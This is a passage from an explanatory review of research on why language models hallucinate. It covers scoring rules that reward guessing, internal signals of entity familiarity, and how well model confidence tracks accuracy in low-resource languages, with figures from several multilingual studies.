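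The proof links producing true statements to recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it produces statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on a set of statements, half of them true and half false. If a model cannot tell a legislator's real constituency from the others, the classifier is wrong half the time, so by this bound nearly everything the model states on the subject will be false.

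The term δ is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that the model rates as more probable than the threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE, but it helps explain how a calibrated model can still hallucinate. For example, a base model with no information about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365. Whichever date it produces, its confidence is 0.3% and it will be right 0.3% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but the user sees only the date, not its confidence.

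The theorem rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- Users' questions follow the same distribution as the training data.
- Each fact is arbitrary, so nothing else in the data helps to predict it.

Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the first three assumptions fail. Political text clearly violates the first, because old articles name ministers who have since left office. The fourth can fail in a way that helps the model guess correctly. For example, a surname common in one region may hint at a legislator's constituency, and the region may hint at the party.

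Kalai and colleagues disagree with several writers they cite who argue that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would be miscalibrated in their sense, because it would abstain far more often than its training text does, and it would be a very limited chatbot. Other theoretical work they cite finds a similar trade-off, in which a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some false statements or leave out some true ones. Still, the theorem applies only to models that imitate their training text closely, and developers can train a chatbot to behave differently.

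### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess after post-training because of the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model is asked for the constituencies of ten legislators and is 20% confident in each answer. If it guesses all ten, it will on average score two points and make eight false statements, whereas abstaining would score zero. Guessing has the higher expected score even at 1% confidence.

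Accuracy rankings favour guessing for the same reason. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the second will score higher on accuracy, and developers who select for accuracy will prefer it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading guide suggests that an abstention may score below a fair answer containing a false statement. They therefore doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will help much, and propose penalising wrong answers in the main benchmarks.

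The point about expected scores is simple mathematics. Its effect on real models is harder to establish, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading schemes and compare the results. Developers also use other information, such as users' ratings, and nobody outside the companies can see how much weight they give each. The argument also applies to models that search the web. When a search finds nothing about a small party, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting failure.

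Some rankings have begun to count wrong answers against models. One is from Artificial Analysis, a company whose rankings developers often cite. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test the company created, makes up 10% of a model's overall score, and a low hallucination rate on the same test makes up 5%.

### How a familiar name can prevent an abstention

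Post-training does teach models to decline some questions. To decline only the questions it can't answer, a model needs some internal sign of whether it has the relevant knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a sign in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, all small open models.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, most clearly in the middle layers. The same components separated known from unknown names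 in all four categories.

In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the "known" component responded to Michael Jordan and LeBron James, while the "unknown" component responded to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and an invented player called Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the "unknown" components were active more often on these titles and the "known" components less often.

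To test whether these components affect what a model does, Ferrando and colleagues changed them directly. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it declined to answer even before the changes. Strengthening the "unknown" component made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that component made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller effect on refusals, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

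Ferrando and colleagues found these components in the base model, before post-training, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. They also found that the "unknown" component works partly by weakening the parts of the model that normally look up facts about a name and carry them to the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that the model declines to answer by default, and that circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names determine whether it answers or says it does not know. When these circuits misfire, the model can hallucinate.

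With a little-known politician, a misfire might happen like this:

1. A user asks which constituency a backbench legislator represents.
2. The legislator's name appears in the training data a few times, perhaps in lists of candidates, so the model treats it as familiar.
3. The sign of familiarity suppresses the default of declining.
4. The model never learned the constituency, or cannot recall it, and produces a plausible one from the same country.

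The problem arises between the second step and the fourth. Familiarity indicates that the model has learned something about a person, but the user may be asking about something else. The same problem occurs with a politician who became a minister after the cutoff, because the model is familiar with the name but not the new job. A newly founded party is more likely to seem unfamiliar, like the new songs.

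Applying the mechanism to local politicians is an inference, since neither study tested them. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded every name about which a model got some facts right but did not meet their standard for "known", and many minor politicians probably fall into that group. The examples of "Michael Joordan" and Wilson Brown suggest that even a small model can sometimes distinguish an unfamiliar name from a familiar one it superficially resembles. If the mechanism does apply to local politicians, a model may be more likely to invent facts about a politician it has encountered a few times than about one it has never encountered.

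### Training in English, confidence in Yorùbá

The language of a question can also affect the tendency to guess. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three small open models before and after tuning them on sets of instructions in high-resource languages. They used two multiple-choice exams, one in 29 languages and one in 42, with the same questions in every language. The questions cover academic and professional subjects, not local politics. They measured confidence by the probabilities a model gave to the answer options.

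In low-resource languages, tuning raised the models' confidence with little or no gain in accuracy. In Yorùbá, which was not in the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Tuning on English examples can thus make a model more confident in Yorùbá without improving its answers. Drawing on earlier research, Huang and colleagues suggest this may happen because tuning makes a model's internal representations of different inputs less varied.

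To reduce the overconfidence they used *label smoothing*, which changes the target that a model learns to match. In ordinary training, the correct option has a target probability of 1 and every other option has 0. The penalty for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 still lowers the penalty, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target, β, from the correct option and spreads it evenly over all K options:

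- Target for the correct option = 1 − β + β/K
- Target for each other option = β/K

With four options and β = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 for the correct option and 0.025 for each of the others. The penalty is now lowest when the model gives the correct option a probability of 92.5%, and it rises if the model becomes more confident than that. When a language model generates text, the options are all the tokens in its vocabulary, so each wrong token gets a far smaller share.

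These are the averages on the 42-language exam for models tuned on one of the instruction sets, OpenHermes:

| Model | | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| | ECE | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% |
| | ECE | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
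| | ECE | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Gemma's calibration error grew sixfold, while Mistral's barely changed. Label smoothing removed most of the increase in all three models with almost no loss of accuracy, and it needed no training data in low-resource languages. Huang and colleagues warn that too much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

Results on the 29-language exam were less uniform. Tuning slightly improved Mistral's calibration, lowering its ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13. It also raised average accuracy by 4 to 12 points, depending on the model and the instruction set, so "little or no gain" describes the low-resource languages, not the averages. Label smoothing lowered the ECE in every case here too, but only by about 0.01 for Llama.

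The main result is in the same direction as that of Terranova and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in seven languages. But the models in this experiment have at most 8 billion parameters, and they could not abstain from answering. A lower ECE also does not show better discrimination, so label smoothing may make a chatbot sound less certain about Nigerian politics in Yorùbá without helping it decide which questions to decline.

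### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience gives the most current figures on guessing. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that always guesses therefore has a rate of nearly 100%, and one that abstains whenever it would be wrong has a rate of 0%, however much either knows.

The models have no access to the web, and Jackson and colleagues report that each prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grading is lenient on hedged guesses, so a reply of "I don't know" that also suggests two possible names counts as an abstention. Any remaining wrong answers are ones the model gave without such a hedge.

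Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, because the company removed those that models had come to answer too easily. The results since then vary enormously between leading models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates are 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. (The effort setting controls how much a model thinks before answering.)

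Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, guesses far more often when it lacks the answer. At maximum effort, it answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly, is 12% out of 21%, or roughly 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

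These differences suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train their models, as Kalai and colleagues argue, and not only on what the models know. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. OpenAI's models have also changed quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only modestly. Those figures predate version 1.1, so they are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

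A high rate does little damage when a model knows most of the answers, but much more when it knows few. In NaijaFacts, models answered an average of 20% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English. The next table applies that accuracy to two models with different hallucination rates, ignoring partly correct answers. It assumes that each model's rate stays the same on unfamiliar subjects, which nobody has established:

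| Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 57% | 12 | 87% |
| 20% | 57% | 46 | 30% |
| 20% | 4% | 3 | 86% |

A model with the same tendency to guess on both subjects would be right in 87% of its answers on one and only 30% on the other. The more cautious model would answer 23 of the 100 questions, but a user could trust most of those answers.

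AA-Omniscience cannot show whether real models behave this way on local politics. Its 42 topics include some in the humanities and social sciences, but Artificial Analysis does not break the results down by country. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions in the original test are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, including the United States and Britain.

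The company has a separate test in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yorùbá and Burmese, with about 400 four-option multiple-choice questions in each. The score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so random guessing gives 25% on average, while abstaining from every question gives 0%.

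## How well confidence tracks accuracy across languages

A chatbot that often guesses could still be useful if its confidence showed which answers were guesses. Researchers have compared confidence with accuracy in more than a hundred languages. Most of the questions they asked the models concern general knowledge, academic subjects or a passage supplied with the question, not local politics.

### Ways of measuring confidence

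The most direct measure comes from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises long answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The correction matters here because models break text in low-resource languages into more tokens, as Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* Suppose a politician's name takes two tokens in English and six in Bengali, and each token has a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.81 in English and 0.53 in Bengali, but the geometric mean is 0.9 in both. Even with the geometric mean, a low value does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about the facts, because the model may be splitting probability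 between two correct answers such as "Macron" and "President Macron".

In a method called P(True), researchers show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as its confidence.

Sampling methods put the same question to a model several times and measure how far the answers agree. One of them, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and calculates

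H = −Σₖ P(Cₖ) log₂ P(Cₖ)

where P(Cₖ) is the share of the total probability that falls in group k. If a model gives ten equally probable answers, eight naming one party leader and two naming another, H is 0.72 bits. If it names ten different people, H is 3.32 bits. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Sampling cannot expose a consistent mistake, though: a model that names the same former minister every time has an entropy of zero.

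Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the answer itself, and it is the only kind most users see. To compare a phrase with accuracy, researchers must first convert it to a number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of scoring "I am not very sure" as 0.3. A scale fitted to English phrases may not suit another language.

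Finally, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal states whether its answer is right. This requires questions with known answers and access to the internal states, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, stated confidence detected errors about as well as internal measures, yet the two hardly correlated. The best method also depends on the model. When Xue and colleagues averaged results over four sets of general questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and its token probabilities 0.65. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.63 and token probabilities 0.74. In *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (2026), Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues compared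 nine methods in 22 languages and found that token probabilities worked best for smaller models and stated confidence for larger ones. Most of the studies below use small open models, so their results may not apply to the stated confidence of a leading chatbot.

### Calibration outside English

Yang and colleagues report that Ahuja and colleagues (2022) showed the early multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R were poorly calibrated on classification tasks, especially in low-resource languages. In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 in six languages and had native speakers judge the answers. In English, 99% of answers sounded certain and 83% were correct. In Hindi, every answer sounded certain but only about 13% were correct. In Amharic, most answers were unintelligible.

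Yang and colleagues trained five models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B, to answer reading comprehension questions in English, then tested them in 12 languages. The models answered 33% of the questions wrong in English and an average of 56% in the other languages. Expected calibration error (ECE) more than doubled, from 0.073 in English to 0.18 in the other languages, and was highest in Hindi and Arabic, at about 0.21. Calibration tended to be worse in languages whose grammar differs more from that of English and in those with a smaller share of the training data.

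*Temperature scaling*, a simple correction, removed much of the error. It divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the model less confident. For mBERT, it cut average ECE from 0.164 to 0.063 when Yang and colleagues chose the constant using English questions, and to 0.059 when they used seven languages. It helped even in languages that were not used to choose the constant.

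More varied training data helped too. Training mBERT on six times as many English examples reduced its ECE from 0.178 to 0.122, but spreading the same number of examples over six languages reduced it to 0.056. mT5 improved far less with the mixed languages, from 0.241 to 0.210. Since each passage contained the answer, these results don't show whether a model's confidence drops when its memory is unreliable.

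The general questions of Xue and colleagues do test memory, along with mathematics and common sense. The table averages three measures of confidence, namely token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence:

| Language | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B ECE | Llama 3.1 8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.230 | 0.69 | 0.228 | 0.67 |
| French | 0.298 | 0.68 | 0.226 | 0.64 |
| Chinese | 0.297 | 0.68 | 0.336 | 0.65 |
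| Japanese | 0.308 | 0.71 | 0.341 | 0.68 |
| Thai | 0.411 | 0.68 | 0.348 | 0.67 |

Calibration was usually worse outside English, although Llama was as well calibrated in French as in English. Discrimination hardly changed across languages. That would be good news for users of other languages, because poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination.

A larger study gives a less hopeful picture. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight families of open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it chose. These are the results for five of the eight:

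| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages | AUROC in English | Average AUROC in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Every model except Olmo 3 was better calibrated in English, and all eight had better discrimination in English. Llama 3's accuracy in Chinese was 23%, slightly below random guessing, which looks like a fault in the test. Without Chinese, its average ECE outside English would still be about 0.22.

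The studies disagree about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones partly because they tested different languages. Xue and colleagues included no low-resource language, while Llama 3's AUROC in the larger study was only 0.58 to 0.61 in Bengali, Swahili and Yorùbá. But it was only 0.71 in French, well below English, so the different questions and confidence measures probably matter too. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) likewise found that confidence from output probabilities became less reliable in low-resource settings, though on a different task, classifying sentences as simple or complex.

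Zhou and colleagues also used Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages. Llama 3's discrimination was better in languages with a larger share of the world's web pages (rank correlation 0.66). Training on more languages seems to help. The gap in ECE between English and other languages fell from 0.055 in Qwen2.5, whose training data covered 29 languages, to 0.016 in Qwen3, whose data covered 119. Qwen3 also had twice as much training data, so the extra languages may not explain the whole improvement.

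Poor calibration can lead users to trust a model too much or too little. On the exam questions, Aya's average confidence was 77% but its accuracy was 49%, so a user who relied on its confidence would accept too many wrong answers. Llama 3's average confidence was 36% and its accuracy was 43%, so a user who relied on its confidence would reject some correct answers.

### The limits of multiple choice

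Llama 3's lowest expected calibration error (ECE) outside English was 0.082, in Yorùbá. But it answered only 27% of the Yorùbá questions correctly, when random guessing among four options gives 25%, and its AUROC was 0.58. The model had almost no usable knowledge in Yorùbá, and was fairly well calibrated because its probabilities were also close to those of a random guess.

Such a result would be unlikely if the questions were not multiple-choice. Suppose a model has no information about who represents a constituency. Given four names, it can assign each a probability of 25% and be perfectly calibrated. Without the names, it must produce one out of thousands or answer that it does not know, and it may invent a plausible one. Options also let a model pick out an answer it could not have recalled, or eliminate the wrong ones. Chatbot users also do not see the probabilities a model assigns to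 the options.

The multiple-choice format limits the main results of Zhou and colleagues, all those of Alfarano and colleagues, and the instruction-tuning results of Huang and colleagues. Two of the five tasks that Datta and colleagues used are also multiple choice. The country questions of Xue and colleagues and the trivia of Krause and colleagues call for a written answer, so they are closer to what people ask chatbots.

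To check whether their findings depended on the multiple-choice format, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3 open questions from MKQA, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine in English and that were then translated. Averaged over four measures of confidence, ECE was 0.176 in English and 0.354 in other languages. For stated confidence alone, it was 0.269 in English and 0.411 in other languages. The gap therefore also appears without answer options. But Japanese had the worst result, and it has a lot of text online, so the check does not show how large the gap is in a low-resource language.

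### Better confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the probabilities for the next token. Zhou and colleagues suspected that this last layer contributed to the problem, so they applied the model's output step to the internal state at each earlier layer and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer.

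In English, calibration improved steadily up to the final layer. In most other languages, it was best in the late-intermediate layers, starting at about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then worsened. The same pattern appeared in all eight model families and in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the late-intermediate layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that training mainly in English adapts the final layer to producing English.

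Their method, LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble), uses the earlier layers as follows:

1. Take a set of questions with known answers in one language, and record every layer's confidence in the model's final answers.
2. Calculate the ECE of each layer.
3. Keep the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer.
4. For each new question in that language, average the probabilities from those layers.
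5. If desired, recalibrate the average with a formula fitted to that language.

For example, the final layer might give an answer a probability of 30%, and the three chosen layers 50%, 60% and 70%. LACE would report 60%. The answer stays the same, and the model needs no further training.

On the exam questions, the averages over all languages were:

| Method | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
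|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| Final layer, recalibrated | 0.202 | 0.63 | 0.092 | 0.68 |
| LACE, steps 1–4 | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
| LACE, steps 1–5 | 0.031 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

Recalibrating the final layer helped Aya, which was overconfident in every language, but did little for Llama 3, whose errors differed between languages. Choosing better layers improved calibration for both models, but improved discrimination only for Llama 3. The last two rows show that the final recalibration step halved Llama 3's ECE but lowered its AUROC. This may be because the recalibration method, isotonic regression, gives many answers exactly the same confidence.

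LACE's gains were much smaller on MKQA's open questions, the task most like asking for a politician's name. There, it reduced Llama 3's ECE from 0.257 to 0.211 in languages other than English but raised it from 0.155 to 0.182 in English. On mathematics problems, it reduced the ECE in languages other than English from 0.384 to 0.193. Using LACE on Senegalese politics in Wolof would also require Wolof questions with known answers. If those questions covered only general knowledge, the layers chosen with them might not be the best ones for local politics.

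### Can a model detect its errors in another language?

A probe can draw on more of a model's internal state than the probability of one answer. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained one in French and tested it in five other languages without giving it any examples in them. For each answer, the probe calculates

confidence = σ(v · Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, a list of numbers. The weights α_ℓ, which add up to 1, determine how much each layer contributes. The list v and the number b turn the weighted average into a score, and σ converts that score into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets α, v and b so that correct answers get high values.

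Kyriakou and colleagues used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and made all the questions open-ended. They excluded questions whose answers change over time, so the test leaves out current officeholders. These are Qwen3's results on MKQA, with the probe reading the model's state at the end of each answer:

| Language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, probe trained in French | AUROC, probe trained in the same language |
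|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The French probe worked almost as well in Spanish and Russian as probes trained in those languages. It did much worse in Japanese, even though a probe trained in Japanese had the highest AUROC. The model's internal states therefore contained information about which Japanese answers were right, but the French probe detected little of it.

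Ordinary confidence measures did worse. Qwen3's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.59 in Spanish and 0.72 in Japanese, because the model usually stated high confidence but was usually wrong. P(True) had a low ECE, between 0.12 and 0.19 in Spanish, Russian and Japanese, but in each language this nearly equalled the model's accuracy, which is what happens when confidence is close to zero for every answer. P(True)'s AUROC was between 0.30 and 0.60, so it was of little use for choosing which answers to trust.

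The probe's calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in two languages than on how similar the languages were. A probe learns how often answers are right in its training set, so its confidence will tend to be too high where the model is less accurate. The same could happen between countries. A probe trained on questions about French politics might be good at telling right answers from wrong ones on questions about Lesotho and still be badly overconfident.

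None of those six languages is low-resource. Datta and colleagues went further by testing hallucination detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They count any answer that does not match the reference answer as a hallucination, so their detectors in effect measure confidence. One detector is a classifier trained on the model's internal states, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy compare repeated answers.

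Three of the tasks ask for a place's capital, its country or its official language. The questions about capitals include minor places such as Irion County in Texas, whose seat is Mertzon. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and an internal-state classifier trained separately in each language, the results on capitals were:

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
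| Model's accuracy | 86% | 74% | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| Detector's AUROC | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors' performance falls far less than the models' accuracy. Accuracy was 64% lower in Urdu than in English, but the AUROC was only 11% lower. The 11% figure understates the detector's decline, however, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector's advantage over chance fell by 30% in Urdu and by half in Hindi, where accuracy also fell by about half. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger on official languages, where average accuracy across the four models fell by about half or more in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, while the AUROC barely changed.

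Marking errors make the fall in accuracy look somewhat larger than it is. The marking rule counted a reply as correct only if it contained the reference answer, so a correct name spelled unusually in Hindi script could count as wrong. Datta and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the rule was right in over 95% of English cases and over 88% of cases in other languages.

Classifiers trained only in English transferred badly to other languages. On capitals, one type had an average AUROC of about 0.80 in English but 0.63 in German and 0.52 to 0.56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, close to chance. After training on all five languages together, it reached 0.67 to 0.72 in the other four. Someone who wants a detector for Bengali therefore needs training examples in Bengali.

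The French probe may have transferred much better partly because of the languages involved. Spanish is close to French, and even Russian has far more training text than Bengali. The choice of layers may also matter. Datta and colleagues took internal states from the final layer, at the first token of the answer, while the French probe used every layer and relied most on the middle ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the final layer is a poor source of confidence outside English, so a probe that uses earlier layers might transfer better to Bengali, though neither study tested this.

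### Reasoning in English or in the local language

Alfarano and colleagues found that when questions were in a low-resource language, telling models to reason in English substantially improved their uncertainty estimates and closed the gap in quality with estimates in high-resource languages. They conclude that the models largely understand questions in low-resource languages but become unreliable when they have to generate text in them.

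On Xue and colleagues' country questions, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities tended to predict accuracy better in the country's own language. The researchers therefore had the model first identify that language and then answer in it. Compared with asking every question in the one language that gave the highest accuracy, this improved the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.77 and reduced the ECE from 0.122 to 0.103. The advantage was less clear for P(True) and stated confidence, the measures not taken directly from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

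The two findings are compatible. Alfarano and colleagues changed only the language of the reasoning and had models choose from a list of options, whereas Xue and colleagues changed the language of the whole exchange and had models recall the answer. GPT-4 generated the questions for the second study and probably favoured well-documented facts. Those questions also concerned countries whose languages have plenty of text. Reasoning in English can make up for a model's poor command of a language, while using the local language can help it recall facts it learned in that language.

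For questions about local politics, models may do better using the local language in some cases and a more widely used language in others. Hungarian has a lot of online text, and most detailed reporting on Hungarian parties is presumably in Hungarian. A question about a small Hungarian party therefore resembles the country questions, and using Hungarian throughout is probably better. For a question in Yorùbá about a Nigerian state election, reasoning in English is more likely to help, because models handle Yorùbá poorly and English is Nigeria's official language and widely used in its press. For a question in Wolof about Senegalese politics, French might work better than English.

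Using English is sometimes associated with better accuracy, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. In NaijaFacts, models did better on Nigerian statistics in English than in Yorùbá. Krause and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered about 19% of the Hindi questions in English, and 44% of those answers were correct, compared with 13% of all its answers to Hindi questions. The model may have switched to English on easier questions, so the change of language may not have caused the improvement. In *MultiNRC* (2025), a test of reasoning in several languages, translating questions into English helped with mathematics but made almost no difference on average to questions that depend on local culture.

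Better uncertainty estimates could still help the model recognise that it should abstain in that case. Reasoning in English could also do harm if the English training data is out of date. The model might then confidently name a minister who has left office, even though more recent reports in the local language identify the successor.

An experiment could settle much of this by asking a model about the same parties and officeholders in English and in the local language, and having it reason in each language for both versions. It would need to use open-ended questions and report ECE and AUROC separately for each of the four combinations of question language and reasoning language. It should also include one country whose politics are mostly reported in its own widely written language, such as Hungary, and one where most written sources are in English or French, such as Nigeria or Senegal.

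## How often models state false facts in low-resource languages

Researchers disagree on whether models state more falsehoods in low-resource languages than in English. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no link between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of text it has online. Three other studies found more hallucination in languages with less text: Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*; Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*; and Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured:

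| | Languages | What they counted | Who judged | Did the model see the source text? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ul Islam and colleagues | 30 | Tokens | A trained detector | No | 11 open models, up to 9 billion parameters |
| Chataigner and colleagues | 19 | Single claims | Another language model | No | 6 open models, 7–72 billion |
| Thoresen and Smart | English, German, Danish, Icelandic | Tokens and answers | A trained classifier | Yes | 5 open models, 0.6–70 billion |
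| Zheng and colleagues | Mainly Chinese, Malay, Tamil | Whole answers | Human experts | No, in the main tests | 3 open models, 7–70 billion |

None of the four focuses on politics.

### Unfaithful answers and false ones

Researchers distinguish *faithfulness* hallucinations, which contradict a text the model was given, from *factuality* hallucinations, which contradict the facts. Suppose a user pastes in an old article about a minister who has since resigned, and asks who holds the post according to the article. The minister's name is the faithful answer, though it is out of date. A model that instead names the successor from memory is unfaithful to the article, even though the successor now holds the post.

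Thoresen and Smart measured faithfulness. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in that passage, with 1,000 test questions per language. Their classifier then labelled each token of the model's answer as supported or unsupported. These are the shares of answers with at least one unsupported token:

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
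|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did worst in Icelandic. Since the passage always contained the answer, the errors suggest difficulty with reading or writing Icelandic rather than missing knowledge. A chatbot might therefore misreport an Icelandic news report even after finding it through a web search. But the test does not measure how often the same model would name the wrong party leader from memory.

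Some of the gap may come from the classifier. It was trained on answers that another model, GPT-5-mini, had deliberately corrupted, and it labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in tests on Danish and German. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may flag correct text, particularly in lower-resource languages.

### Tokens, claims and answers

Hallucination rates can be much higher when measured per answer than per token. In Danish, the classifier flagged 17% of Qwen3-0.6B's tokens but 52% of its answers, because one wrong date or name makes a whole answer count as hallucinated.

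The study of 30 languages also counted tokens, but it tested what models remember. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers picked articles at random from each language's own Wikipedia, and GPT-4 wrote two questions about each one, for a total of 51,133 questions.
2. The models answered at length without seeing the articles.
3. A detector compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens it judged to be hallucinated.
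4. The researchers corrected the count for the detector's own mistakes.

The correction uses this formula:

hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

Here H is the number of tokens the detector flags and N is the number of tokens in all the answers. P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. The estimate is then 800 hallucinated tokens, or 8% of all tokens.

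Each model's average rate across all languages was between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Models that officially support more languages had higher rates, but this finding is based on only a handful of model families.

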